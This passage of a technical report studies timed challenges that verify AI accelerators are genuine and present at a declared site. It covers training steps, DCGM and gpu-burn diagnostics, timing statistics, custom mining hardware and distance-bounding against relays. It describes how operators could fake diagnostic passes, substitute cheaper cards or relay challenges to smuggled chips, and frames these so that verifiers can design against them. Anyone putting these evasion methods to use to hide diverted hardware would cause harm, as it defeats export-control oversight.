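1. The operator sends hashes of the training data, the current weights and the optimiser's state (running averages that many training methods keep for each weight).
2. The verifier sends a seed, which decides the next batches and any other random choices.
3. The chip runs the steps, hashes the new state, signs the hash with the device key and returns it before the deadline.
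4. The verifier later picks some of the chips at random, obtains their old state and batches, and repeats the steps.

The operator still chooses the model, and could choose one full of zeros that takes hardly any work to train. Miners in Komargodski and colleagues' scheme have the same incentive. To prevent this, the starting state would need a verified training history going back to random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust.

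Training a model with a billion weights takes about six operations per weight per token, so a step that covers 100,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is 0.6 seconds at an H100's full 16-bit speed, but training often reaches only about 40% of full speed, so a genuine H100 might need 1.5 seconds. Meeting a deadline that allows for this proves only 40% of an H100's speed, a weaker result than a dense matrix multiplication gives. The seed and the hash are tiny, so 1.5 seconds is ample time to send the seed to another continent and get the hash back, and the deadline doesn't rule out case B.

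Checking is slow as well. The weights and optimiser state come to 12 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, which take nearly 10 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Sending them from 10,000 chips one after another would take 27 hours, and repeating the steps on one trusted H100 would take another four hours. A model with eight billion weights needs 96 gigabytes for the same data, which does not fit on one H100. Training is then split across several chips that wait for one another, and the verifier would need a separate commitment and deadline for each chip's share.

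Inference suits a timed test better than training does. To write one token for a single user, a chip ordinarily reads all the weights, and it cannot start on the next token until it has chosen this one. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, so 300 tokens take at least 6.3 seconds from an H100's HBM and 68 seconds from ordinary server memory. Writing tokens this way resembles the chain of repeated memory reads that would test bandwidth, and the verifier can check the answer in one pass. But programmers have found ways to read the weights less often. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. The verifier would have to allow for the best such method. A commercial service also handles many users at once, which slows each reply, so the operator would probably have to clear the chip of other work for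 the test.

### What the verifier would see

Repeating even one training step requires a complete checkpoint, which for an AI company may be its most valuable secret. It also requires the examples in that step. Jia and colleagues let the trainer withhold the data until the verifier asks for it, and give the share that the verifier can then expect to see as

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

where Q is the number of stretches checked per epoch, k the steps in each stretch, S the steps per epoch and E the number of epochs. For their classifier, with 390 steps in each of 200 epochs, checking one stretch of 100 steps per epoch reveals practically every picture. Checking a few stretches of the whole run would reveal far less data, but still the whole model. Su and colleagues state that their method provides no data privacy during disputes.

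A zero-knowledge proof would show that the steps were correct without revealing the weights or the data. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method, and Su and colleagues still describe such proofs as too resource-intensive for routine training of large models. Another option is to repeat the work inside protected hardware, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* does. But Srivastava and colleagues point out that this protection fails if an attacker extracts the attestation key from a single GPU, and a verifier who trusted those keys would have less need for the test. Inference on a public model avoids the problem, because the verifier already has the weights and can send its own prompts.

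If seeds arrived every few minutes for a month, training records would set a minimum for the total work done in that month, and so for the number of accelerators the operator kept busy, wherever they were. An occasional challenge can't establish this, but keeping the records would slow the operator's work all month. Su and colleagues' method adds 14.3% to the computation, and RepOps slowed a small language model by about 60%. An artificial challenge that occupied the chip for one minute a day would take up 0.07% of its time and reveal nothing about the operator's models or data.

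## Can existing diagnostics and burn-in tests be used as challenges?

Data centres already take accelerators out of service occasionally to run test workloads, because one faulty chip can hold up a training run that uses thousands. These tests measure arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, which a performance-bound challenge also has to measure. If a verifier could reuse them, operators would not have to accept a new kind of interruption.

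### The tests that operators run

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), its software for managing fleets of GPUs, includes a set of diagnostics. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels, each of which includes the tests of the levels below it. The times in the table are upper limits for machines with H100-generation GPUs.

| Level | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
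| 1 | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | Checks of drivers, libraries and recorded faults |
| 2 | 2.5 min | 10.5 min | Memory contents, memory bandwidth, links to the host and other GPUs |
| 3 | 10 min | 35 min | Sustained matrix multiplication, power draw, communication between GPUs |
| 4 | 45 min | 2.25 h | Longer memory tests and rapid swings in power |

The level 2 memory test fills at least 75% of the GPU's memory with a fixed pattern, reads it back, and repeats this with four more patterns. At level 3, one test multiplies large matrices in 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic while writing and reading data throughout the memory. Another fails the GPU if it cannot reach 75% of its target power. A level 4 run typically takes about an hour and a half, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support page.

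A simpler open-source program, gpu-burn, runs GPUs at full load to check for errors. According to a code walk-through published on Tencent Cloud, it repeatedly multiplies 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, for 10 seconds by default. The program's manual page, Debian's *gpu-burn* (2024), lists its default memory use as 90% of what is available and gives an hour-long run as an example. Microway, which publishes its own version, warns that the program makes GPUs very hot and disclaims liability for any damage.

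Supercomputer centres use High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark used to rank the world's fastest machines. It solves a large set of linear equations, Ax = b, which takes about ⅔n³ operations for n equations.

### How Microsoft finds slow machines

*SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Microsoft uses to test GPUs in its Azure cloud. The system is meant to detect wear that spare parts hide. An A100, for example, replaces failing rows of memory with spare ones, so it keeps working but may gradually slow down. SuperBench runs benchmarks ranging from single matrix multiplications to training whole language models.

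Xiong and colleagues did not know in advance which machines were defective, so they had to infer normal speed from the benchmark results. Each benchmark run produces one or more speed readings. The system compares the full distributions of readings from two machines and scores their similarity between 0 and 1. It takes the most typical machine as its reference, excludes every machine with a similarity to it of 0.95 or less, and chooses a new reference from the rest. It repeats this until the excluded group stops changing. Later checks count a difference only when a machine is slower than the reference.

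Over 90 days, Microsoft ran SuperBench on about 3,000 machines containing more than 24,000 newly installed A100s, and it marked 10.36% of the machines as defective. The network adapter test caught 6.04% of the machines, the test of the link between GPU and host caught 2.03%, and the GPU matrix multiplication test caught only 0.23%. A challenge with a similar limit would rarely fail a new, honest machine for slow arithmetic. Older machines may do worse. In one cluster, the average time between incidents on a machine fell from 719 hours after the first incident to 152 hours after the twentieth.

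### Why a distrustful verifier cannot rely on a pass

Operators run diagnostics to find their own faulty chips, so they have no reason to cheat, and the tools give them a lot of control. According to NVIDIA's *Diagnostics*, a newer guide to DCGM, values typed on the command line override NVIDIA's thresholds, and a setting specifies where the test program is, so an operator could substitute a different program. Other options make DCGM ignore chosen error codes or run on a list of "fake gpus", a feature meant for internal testing. With gpu-burn, the user can supply the code that compares the results.

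The inputs are often predictable too. One optional level 4 test fills the memory, waits a minute and looks for bits that have changed, which closely resembles the residency test on the H100. But the patterns are all ones and all zeros, so a decoy with no memory could report the expected result. gpu-burn multiplies the same two matrices every time. An 80-gigabyte chip has room for more than 250 of these products in 32-bit arithmetic, but an impostor could compute one and copy it. Some of DCGM's memory tests use random patterns, but the machine under test chooses them itself and also checks whether it read them back correctly.

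At the end, DCGM prints a report in plain text or JSON. Anyone can type "Pass" and a plausible bandwidth into such a report. The device key could sign it, but a decoy has that key and can sign a false one. Reading the GPU's activity counters would not help either, because a host with full privileges can reset or forge them, according to Monfared and colleagues.

SuperBench is also weak as a challenge because it bases its standard for normal performance on the machines it is testing. If an operator replaced most of a fleet with weaker chips, those chips would become the norm and the remaining genuine ones would look fast. A verifier therefore needs limits measured on chips it trusts.

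Even an honestly reported result covers only what the test examined. NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Plugins* warns that a pass "is not a general statement that the GPU is healthy".

### Four changes

To turn a diagnostic into a challenge, a designer has to change four things. The verifier must supply a fresh seed, so that the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The answer must depend on every step, so that the chip can't skip any. The verifier must time the reply with its own clock, because the host can falsify any time measured inside the machine. And the verifier must be able to check the answer with little computation.

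HPL already comes close on the last point. With 90,000 equations in 64-bit numbers, the matrix fills 65 gigabytes, and an H100 would need at least 7 seconds to solve them at its rated 64-bit speed. The solution is 90,000 numbers, or 0.7 megabytes. To check it, the verifier generates A and b from the seed and tests whether Ax is close enough to b, so small rounding differences between chips don't matter. This takes about 30,000 times fewer multiply-adds than solving the equations. However, a correct solution doesn't prove that the chip used 64-bit arithmetic throughout. For some matrices, a program can do most of the calculation in a faster, less precise format that takes up less memory, and then correct the result. The verifier would have to set its deadline for the fastest such method.

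If no formula can check the whole answer, the verifier can check random parts of it, such as rows of a matrix product. TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a network that checks its members' solutions to computational problems this way and penalises members whose solutions fail.

Chutes, a network that runs AI models on GPUs belonging to anonymous owners, already uses a timed matrix test to check those GPUs. Each GPU carries out a series of matrix multiplications and returns only diagonal slices of the matrices. With a single multiplication, a cheater could skip nearly all the work, because computing only the diagonal of an n×n product takes n² multiply-adds, compared with n³ for the whole product. If the next multiplication in the series uses the whole product, the cheater needs the other entries as well. Chutes says the test stops owners from passing off a weak GPU as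 a stronger one, but it keeps the code private and gives no error rates.

### Rewriting a memory-bandwidth test

DCGM's bandwidth test is simple enough to convert step by step. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Bandwidth Plugin*, it uses an operation called TRIAD from STREAM, a standard memory benchmark:

a(i) = b(i) + q × c(i)

The test has the GPU read arrays b and c and write array a, then divides the bytes moved by the time taken to get the bandwidth. Each array holds 67 million four-byte numbers, so the three together take up about 0.8 gigabytes, or 1% of an H100's memory. At the H100's rated bandwidth, one pass through them takes a quarter of a millisecond, far too short to time over a network.

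Repeating the sweep would not be enough, even if each sweep used the results of the one before. Every array would still be a multiple of the original b plus a multiple of the original c, so an impostor could work out the final multiples on paper and do one sweep instead of fifty. The converted test therefore has to mix the numbers in a way that prevents this shortcut.

1. The verifier makes b and c 30 gigabytes each, and drops a, since nothing would force the chip to store it. It generates the two arrays from a secret of its own, different for each registered chip, and sends them once. The operator can keep them on a local disk and load them before each test.
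2. The chip uses 32-bit whole numbers instead of floating point, so that every correct chip gets identical results.
3. The verifier sends a fresh seed, which sets the first value of q, and starts its clock.
4. Each of the GPU's roughly 270,000 threads goes through its own 220 kilobytes of data. It combines every b(i) + q × c(i) with a running value, using exclusive-or and multiplication. At full memory speed, an H100 has time for about 30 integer operations on each pair of numbers, so the mixing has to be much lighter than a cryptographic hash.
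5. The chip puts the threads' final values into a Merkle tree. The root sets q for the next sweep, so that sweep can't start until this one has finished.
6. After fifty sweeps, the chip signs the fifty roots, 1.6 kilobytes in all, and returns them. The verifier stops its clock.
7. The verifier picks 100 threads at random from different sweeps. The chip returns their final values with the hashes that connect them to the roots. The verifier regenerates those threads' data from its secret, about 22 megabytes in total, and repeats the mixing.

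A laptop could do the last step in well under a second. As with the repeated readings of a 60-gigabyte dataset, the fifty sweeps take at least 0.9 seconds from HBM and almost 10 seconds from ordinary server memory. The deadline would be slightly longer than a real H100 needs, with some allowance for differences among healthy chips.

A designer would still have to run this on real hardware and look for shortcuts in the mixing. Several cheaper cards could also split the data, because the threads work independently within a sweep.

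### What diagnostics offer, and what a test costs

Existing diagnostics give the designer a starting point for the challenge code. DCGM's bandwidth test tries several ways of reading the memory and keeps the fastest, and its matrix tests use NVIDIA's own library. Vendor code may still be too slow to base a deadline on, a problem SAGE reports with NVIDIA's assembler.

The pass thresholds are less useful. For the PCIe version of the H100, NVIDIA's sample settings require 1.23 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 60% of the card's rating, and 15.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 30% of its rating. These limits are loose because they only have to catch broken chips. An RTX 5090 gaming card would meet both, going by its rated speeds. AMD is looser still, and its *System Validation* says most tests have an expected range rather than a strict pass or fail.

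Operators also set aside time for testing. NVIDIA suggests a quick test before a machine accepts work, a medium one after a failed job, and a long one before a machine returns to service. Microsoft's test platform can run any DCGM level with a single command. *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026) presents a similar system for checking AMD clusters before they go into use. A verifier could add a challenge to these sessions, but an operator who knows the schedule could borrow accelerators for the day, so some challenges would have to be unannounced.

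Operators accept these interruptions because testing prevents enough failures to justify the time it takes. In a simulation by Xiong and colleagues, running every benchmark before each job and after each incident took 100 hours per machine in 30 days. Choosing benchmarks according to each machine's risk of failure cut this to 8 hours. With this selection, the average time between incidents was 262 hours, compared with 12 hours for untested machines. A bandwidth test converted into a challenge would give the operator some of the same benefit, since it would also reveal slow memory.

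On a machine with eight GPUs, a level 2 run can take 84 GPU-minutes away from other work, a level 3 run 280 and a level 4 run 1,080. The converted test needs about a second for the sweeps. Loading the arrays and moving the current job out and back would add perhaps 10 seconds, or most of a minute in confidential mode, so each test should take at most about one GPU-minute.

That estimate assumes that a chip can pause without disturbing others, but in a large training run, one paused chip holds up all the rest. If 1,000 accelerators were training together and the verifier tested them one at a time, at a minute each, the whole job would lose almost 17 hours. Testing them all in the same minute would delay the job by one minute, and would also prevent one chip from answering for several others.

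## How far ahead of the best impostor is a genuine chip?

The deadline for the converted bandwidth test includes an allowance for differences among healthy chips. The allowance has to be large enough for honest operators to pass but small enough that weaker hardware fails. To choose it, the verifier has to know how much the reply times of genuine chips vary and how quickly the best available impostor could reply.

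### Setting the limit

Reply times vary for both genuine chips and impostors, and the two ranges may overlap. The verifier sets a time limit and accepts any correct reply that arrives within it. A genuine reply that arrives after the limit is a false alarm, and an impostor's correct reply that arrives within it is a miss. A longer limit means fewer false alarms but more misses. The timing margin is the fastest reply time an impostor could achieve minus the slowest genuine reply time the verifier wants to accept. If the margin is negative, no limit can accept all the genuine replies the verifier wants to accept and still reject every impostor.

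If both sets follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and their averages are Δ apart, a limit halfway between the averages produces each kind of error with probability

Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose a genuine chip finishes a challenge in 1 second on average and an impostor in 1.05 seconds, with random delays that have a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. A limit of 1.025 seconds would reject the genuine chip about 20% of the time and accept the impostor about as often. Letting a late chip try again makes the test worse, because although a genuine chip would almost never fail five tries in a row, the impostor would pass at least one of the five 67% of the time.

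Averaging works much better, because the average of n reply times has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With 25 replies, the standard deviation falls to 0.006 seconds and the probability of each error to about one in 65,000. Monfared and colleagues' continuous test subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each reply time and accepts the chip if the average is no longer than 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of solved challenges per second.

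Averaging removes random delay but leaves constant differences in speed untouched. That helps the verifier with the 0.05 seconds between the chip and the impostor, but genuine chips also differ constantly from one another. Suppose their average times have a standard deviation of 1.5%. The spread of the averages over all genuine chips is then

√(0.015² + 0.03²/n)

| Replies averaged | False alarms if all chips are equally fast | False alarms if chips differ by 1.5% |
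|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 12% |
| 25 | 0.0015% | 6.1% |
| 100 | Practically none | 5.1% |
| No limit | None | 4.8% |

Out of 10,000 honest chips, about 480 would fail however long the verifier went on testing, and they would always be the same 480.

Like averaging, a longer challenge makes network delay matter less, because the delay stays the same while the impostor falls further behind, by half a second in a ten-second challenge. But the differences between honest chips grow in the same proportion, and a longer time limit also gives a decoy more time to forward the task. The verifier could instead time each chip at registration and set an individual limit for it, but an operator could slow the chip down during that test to get a looser limit.

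### Rated speeds

The size of Δ depends on which hardware the operator can get. The table lists several accelerators, a gaming card and a server processor. NVIDIA's headline arithmetic speeds for data-centre chips often assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. Random matrices have no such zeros, so the table gives the "dense" speed, which is half the headline figure. A verifier that set its time limit from the headline figure would reject every genuine chip.

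The B200's figures come from a server maker's product guide, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU*. The figures for the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, come from the trade press, in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer could not find an official datasheet, and the reply suggested asking the sales team. Rubin is NVIDIA's newest generation, now in full production, and Vera is the server processor NVIDIA pairs with it.

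| Chip | Dense 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | NVIDIA |
| H100, socketed | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | NVIDIA |
| H200, socketed | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | NVIDIA |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | TweakTown |
| B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 7.7 | Lenovo Press |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 | NVIDIA |
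| RTX 5090 gaming card | 210 | 32 | 1.79 | NVIDIA |
| Vera server processor | Not listed | Up to 1,500 | 1.2 | NVIDIA |

Chips with the same model name can differ in arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The H100 that plugs into a PCIe slot has about three quarters of the socketed version's arithmetic speed and 60% of its bandwidth. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a socketed H100 that has the full arithmetic speed but uses 94 gigabytes of an older type of memory, with a bandwidth of only 2.4 terabytes per second. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested a similar version. A genuine chip of this kind would fail a bandwidth test designed for the 80-gigabyte model. NVIDIA lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second in one system and 19.2 in another. The verifier therefore needs a separate limit for each version, preferably measured on real chips.

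### Which chips pass which tests

In the bandwidth test, the chip reads 60 gigabytes fifty times. At rated speed, an H100 needs 0.9 seconds and an H20 needs only 0.75, so the H20 passes. But the H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to multiply two large matrices. A verifier that tested only bandwidth could therefore mistake an H20 for an H100.

An RTX 5090 has the opposite strengths. It multiplies matrices faster than an H20, so it could pass an arithmetic test designed for the H20, but it has a third of the H20's memory and less than half its bandwidth. To rule out both substitutions, the verifier has to test arithmetic, memory capacity and bandwidth.

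A genuine chip's lead also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The RTX 5090 gaming card performs 210 trillion operations per second when it keeps its running totals in 32 bits. With 16-bit totals, its speed doubles to 419 trillion, which is faster than an A100. If an arithmetic test for A100s tolerated the extra rounding error, an RTX 5090 would pass it.

Using 8-bit integers avoids rounding, but NVIDIA has cut integer speed drastically on its newest chips. A Rubin GPU does 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100 and 838 trillion for an RTX 5090. An integer challenge would therefore run much slower on NVIDIA's most advanced accelerator than on a gaming card. A designer could instead put small whole numbers through the 16-bit floating-point units. A 32-bit floating-point total of whole numbers is exact as long as it stays below about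 16.8 million. With random signed 8-bit entries, the totals in a matrix product 32,768 wide are typically around a million, so the results should be exact in practice if the hardware keeps full 32-bit totals. The time limit would still have to account for older chips that can do the same multiplication faster with their integer units.

Two RTX 5090s could also beat an H100 in the converted bandwidth test. Together they have 64 gigabytes of memory and 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If they split the data, they could finish in about 0.84 seconds, which would make the timing margin negative. NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, while *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. A 75-gigabyte dataset would require three cards, and a matrix test at full H100 speed would require five. Five cards would cost about $10,000,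 compared with $4,000 for two, which is still well below the price of an H100.

Server processors have improved too. One with eight channels of DDR5 memory takes almost 10 seconds for the fifty readings, but Vera takes about 2.5, which cuts the H100's advantage from elevenfold to less than threefold. Vera would still miss a 1-second limit by about 1.5 seconds. The gap in arithmetic may also be smaller than it seems. Intel has put matrix units in its server processors since 2023, and each core can do up to 1,024 16-bit operations per clock cycle. At 2 gigahertz, 128 such cores would peak at around 260 trillion operations per second, about a quarter of an H100's rate.

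Newer data-centre chips pass the tests for older ones, except where integer speed has dropped. An H200 matches or beats an H100 in arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth, and a B200 has about 2.3 times as much of each as an H100. One B200 could therefore answer for two H100s at once, even if each H100 had to hold its own 60-gigabyte dataset. One Rubin could just about answer for four. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* prices a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so buying one would free two H100s, together worth $50,000 to $60,000, for smuggling.

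This is case D with a stronger chip, and challenging the two H100 keys at once does not expose it. If the B200 is registered too, the verifier can challenge all three keys together, and the B200 cannot keep up. If nobody has registered it, the verifier learns only that the site has at least the computing power of two H100s. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to limit a country's total computing power, provided the B200 was not supposed to be somewhere else.

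### How much do identical chips differ?

*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured how much identical GPUs vary, testing more than 90% of the GPUs in five computing centres, including Summit, a supercomputer with 27,648 V100s. Each GPU multiplied the same pair of large matrices 100 times per run. Excluding outliers, the range of times was 5% of the median at one centre and 7% to 9% at the other four. For a normal distribution, a range of 8% measured this way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5%, as in the example above. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

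Most of this variation comes from differences between GPUs that persist from run to run. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on the same GPU, the time typically varied by 0.12% on Summit and 0.44% on another cluster of V100s, comparable to SAGE's spread on a single A100. On a cluster of AMD GPUs, the figure was 6%. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs in one cluster were also outliers when training an image classifier. *GEM* (2026) likewise found that the same GPUs in a machine remained the slowest and fastest when the amount of work changed.

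Small manufacturing differences are one reason that two chips of the same model run at different speeds. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that these differences change how much current leaks through a chip and how fast its clock can run. In a comparison of two V100s, both were at about 44°C and drew nearly the same power, but one was 8% slower. A GPU raises its clock speed until it reaches its power limit, here 300 watts, and then lowers it. One V100 reached the limit at around 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440.

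Programs limited by memory varied by only about 1%. They used less power, so nearly all the V100s could run at their highest clock speed throughout. A bandwidth challenge may therefore allow a much tighter time limit than a matrix challenge, and could fail an impostor that is only a few per cent slower. But the mixing step in the converted bandwidth test would bring back some of the variation if it did enough arithmetic to push chips to their power limits.

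Newer fleets vary at least as much. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs at Meta, from the V100 to the H200. Times varied between GPUs by 1.6% to 14%, depending on the test. A typical GPU's own times also varied by 1% to 6.5% over 1,000 repetitions, considerably more than those of Sinha and colleagues' V100s.

Golden and colleagues also recorded the average clock speeds of 286,212 busy H100s, which ranged from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz. A chip at the bottom of that range does arithmetic at 48% of the speed of one at the top. The H100s were presumably running different jobs, so the range would be narrower if they all ran the same challenge. But if the time limit were loose enough for a chip at 945 megahertz, a B200 could answer for four H100s, judging by arithmetic speed alone.

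The verifier can instead accept that some honest chips will fail and examine those separately. This also helps the operator, since an unusually slow chip often has a fault. When Sinha and colleagues reported outliers in a cluster cooled with mineral oil, its operators marked the oil-stirring pump for investigation.

### Heat, power limits and other work

A GPU lowers its clock speed when it overheats. Golden and colleagues found that software temperature limits accounted for 76% of clock changes during their repeated multiplications. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that H200s at the rear of the server, where the air is warmer, ran hotter and slower than those at the front. In Sinha and colleagues' study, water-cooled V100s had a much narrower range of temperatures than air-cooled ones, but the speeds of both groups varied about as much.

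Heat also builds up over time. In *Green500* (2026), researchers ran the Linpack benchmark 40 times on each machine in a cluster of H100s, once with pauses for cooling and once without. Without the pauses, several machines slowed down considerably over successive runs because the thermal pads that carry heat away from the chip were faulty. A one-second challenge to a cool chip would probably not reveal this fault, but in the middle of a training run the chip would already be hot. The verifier could let it cool for a few minutes first, but the operator would lose more work.

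Data centres may also limit the power of their GPUs to save energy. The *Green500* researchers tried limits from 350 to 700 watts on their H100s. A lower limit slows arithmetic and makes chips differ more. On a cluster of 12 V100s, Sinha and colleagues found that the variation doubled from 9% to 18% when they lowered the limit from 300 to 150 watts. A verifier can ask the operator to remove the power limit during the test, which is simpler than setting a deadline for every possible limit.

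Other work on the same chip, such as the language models that slowed Monfared and colleagues' challenges, causes even more uncertainty, because the delay depends on what that work is. Even without a competing job, real training is less regular than a benchmark. In a training run on more than 64,000 GPUs, Golden and colleagues found that the median step took 19.3 seconds, but one step in twenty took more than 21.6 seconds. A deadline based on training steps would have to be 12% above the median to accept 95% of them. An artificial challenge on an otherwise idle chip avoids most of this variation.

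### What mining shows about purpose-built hardware

The best impostor might be a machine that nobody sells yet. Monfared and colleagues argue that memory-hard puzzles make custom chips relatively inefficient. The cryptocurrency Ethereum relied on the same idea from 2015 until it ended mining in September 2022, and miners had a strong financial incentive to find a way around it.

Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, was meant to keep ordinary graphics cards competitive. Each attempt made 64 reads of 128 bytes from random places in a large dataset, with each address depending on the reads before. The dataset began at about 1 gigabyte and grew to more than 5. Anyone could check a solution without storing the dataset, by rebuilding the few pieces it used from a much smaller cache. An attempt moves 8,192 bytes, so the greatest possible number of attempts per second is

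B / 8,192

where B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For an RTX 3090 gaming card, with 936 gigabytes per second, that comes to 114 million. Miners got about 120 million by running the memory faster than its rated speed, so the puzzle really did measure bandwidth.

In April 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain nevertheless announced a purpose-built machine, the Antminer E3, which made 180 million attempts per second on 800 watts. Six mid-range graphics cards could do about the same on similar power, so the custom machine had little advantage at first. By 2022 Bitmain's E9 was making 2.4 billion attempts per second on 1,920 watts, which was about 20 times as fast as an RTX 3090 and took around a third of the electricity per attempt.

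The E9's speed matters more than its efficiency to a verifier that times replies. At 8,192 bytes per attempt, it read about 20 terabytes per second, nearly as much as six H100s. Ethash's dataset was small and its attempts were independent, so the work was easier to spread over many memory channels. A 60-gigabyte dataset and fifty dependent sweeps would make such a machine more expensive, but each sweep still consists of many independent threads. High bandwidth is therefore weak evidence of an accelerator if an operator can afford custom hardware.

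ProgPoW, proposed in 2018 as a replacement for Ethash, was meant to use nearly everything in a graphics card, including its registers, cache, arithmetic units and memory. It generated a new random sequence of instructions every few minutes, so a chip built for one fixed calculation would not work. Its designers estimated that a custom chip would be only 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient as a graphics card, compared with about 2 times for Ethash. Ethereum never adopted ProgPoW, so no one had the same incentive to prove this estimate wrong. In 2020 an outside researcher found that its 64-bit seed was too short, so a custom chip could avoid most of the memory reads by searching for inputs that led to a seed it had already worked through.

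A verifier could borrow ProgPoW's main idea by having each seed change the mixing instructions as well as the data. This would matter most if a challenge stayed in use for years. Ten thousand H100s cost $250 million to $300 million, so an operator who wanted to divert that many could afford to develop a special machine for a test that never changed.

Matrix multiplication leaves less room for this kind of advantage, because the H100's tensor cores are already designed for it. A custom chip could leave out the H100's other functions to save some silicon and power. But a company that could match an H100's matrix speed would already have most of what it needs to build its own AI accelerator.

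## Can a decoy pass the challenge to a distant accelerator?

An operator who has smuggled an H100 abroad doesn't need a custom chip to imitate one, because the real H100 can compute the answers. In case B, a decoy near the landmark forwards each challenge to that H100 and signs the answer it returns, so only the extra travel time can expose the relay.

### Distance bounding

In 1988 the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt described mafia fraud, in which a cheat near the verifier forwards every question to an honest key holder far away and returns the answers. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) presented the first full protocol against it. The verifier sends one random bit, the device immediately returns a bit that depends on it, and the verifier times the exchange. They repeat this many times, and the device then signs a record of all the bits. As in ping-based verification, each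 reply time limits how far away the device can be.

*An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) adapted the idea to contactless smartcards. The card and the reader first use a shared key and fresh random numbers to compute two strings of bits. In each round, the reader sends a bit that selects which string the card takes its next bit from. An attacker who questions the card ahead of time must guess which string the reader will select, and gets the right bit three quarters of the time. The chance of passing 64 rounds this way is about one in 100 million.

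The card does almost no work in the timed rounds. This is because, according to slides on *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre-computation*, an attacker could run a card that needed noticeable time to compute at a higher clock speed, and use the time saved to answer from farther away. A performance-bound challenge has this weakness because it takes a long time by design.

Two other frauds matter here. In terrorist fraud, the distant key holder willingly helps an accomplice near the verifier without handing over the key. In distance hijacking, which Cas Cremers and colleagues named in 2012, a dishonest distant device uses honest devices near the verifier to appear near.

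Parno's cuckoo attack is a mafia fraud, and Fink proposed detecting it from the extra time that a forwarded signature takes. Case C is similar when a relay does the computing. The separated security part works as its manufacturer intended, and the operator has it sign an answer computed elsewhere. Case D resembles distance hijacking, because one working chip makes ninety-nine absent ones look present. Case B is closest to terrorist fraud, except that the operator has no reason to keep the key from its own decoy.

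That exception removes a standard defence. Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*, extended Brands and Chaum's scheme so that a key holder who gives an accomplice enough help to pass also gives away the key. This deters people who want to keep their keys private, but not an operator who has already copied the key into a decoy. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol does not cover collusion; slides on *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005) list among its assumptions that the prover "does not collude with an attacker".

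A distance bound on the key alone therefore cannot expose case B, since the decoy has the key and is near. The timed exchange has to include the computation. For *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented a B200 and had 169 internet probes around the world time an ordinary network connection to its host. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the replying machine within 79 kilometres of that probe, and the probes together placed it within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre. They acknowledge that a relay could defeat network timing, and they rely on a hardware fingerprint of the GPU to prevent this. But the GPU took no part in the timed exchange, so a host could answer the probes while the right B200, with the right fingerprint, ran in another country.

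### How far away can the helper be?

Call the accelerator that does the work for the decoy the helper. Suppose a genuine chip needs C milliseconds for the task, and the time limit allows s milliseconds more than a genuine reply normally takes. The helper may be faster than the genuine chip, so let a be the fraction of C that it saves. The relay has s + aC milliseconds to spare for the extra journey. A signal in fibre covers 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go there and back, so the relay passes only if the helper's distance d from the decoy satisfies

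d ≤ 100 × (s + aC)

in kilometres. With a radio or satellite link, the 100 becomes 150.

In SAGE's best version, the checksum took 494.1 milliseconds on average, and the limit was 2.3 milliseconds higher. An identical A100 could therefore answer in time from up to 230 kilometres away. A helper that needs 10% less time saves another 49.4 milliseconds, so it could be up to about 5,200 kilometres away. The table compares this with a 10-millisecond task that has the same 2.3 milliseconds of slack.

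| Time the helper needs | 494-millisecond task | 10-millisecond task |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a genuine chip | 230 km | 230 km |
| 10% less | 5,170 km | 330 km |
| Half | Anywhere on earth | 730 km |
| None at all | Anywhere on earth | 1,230 km |

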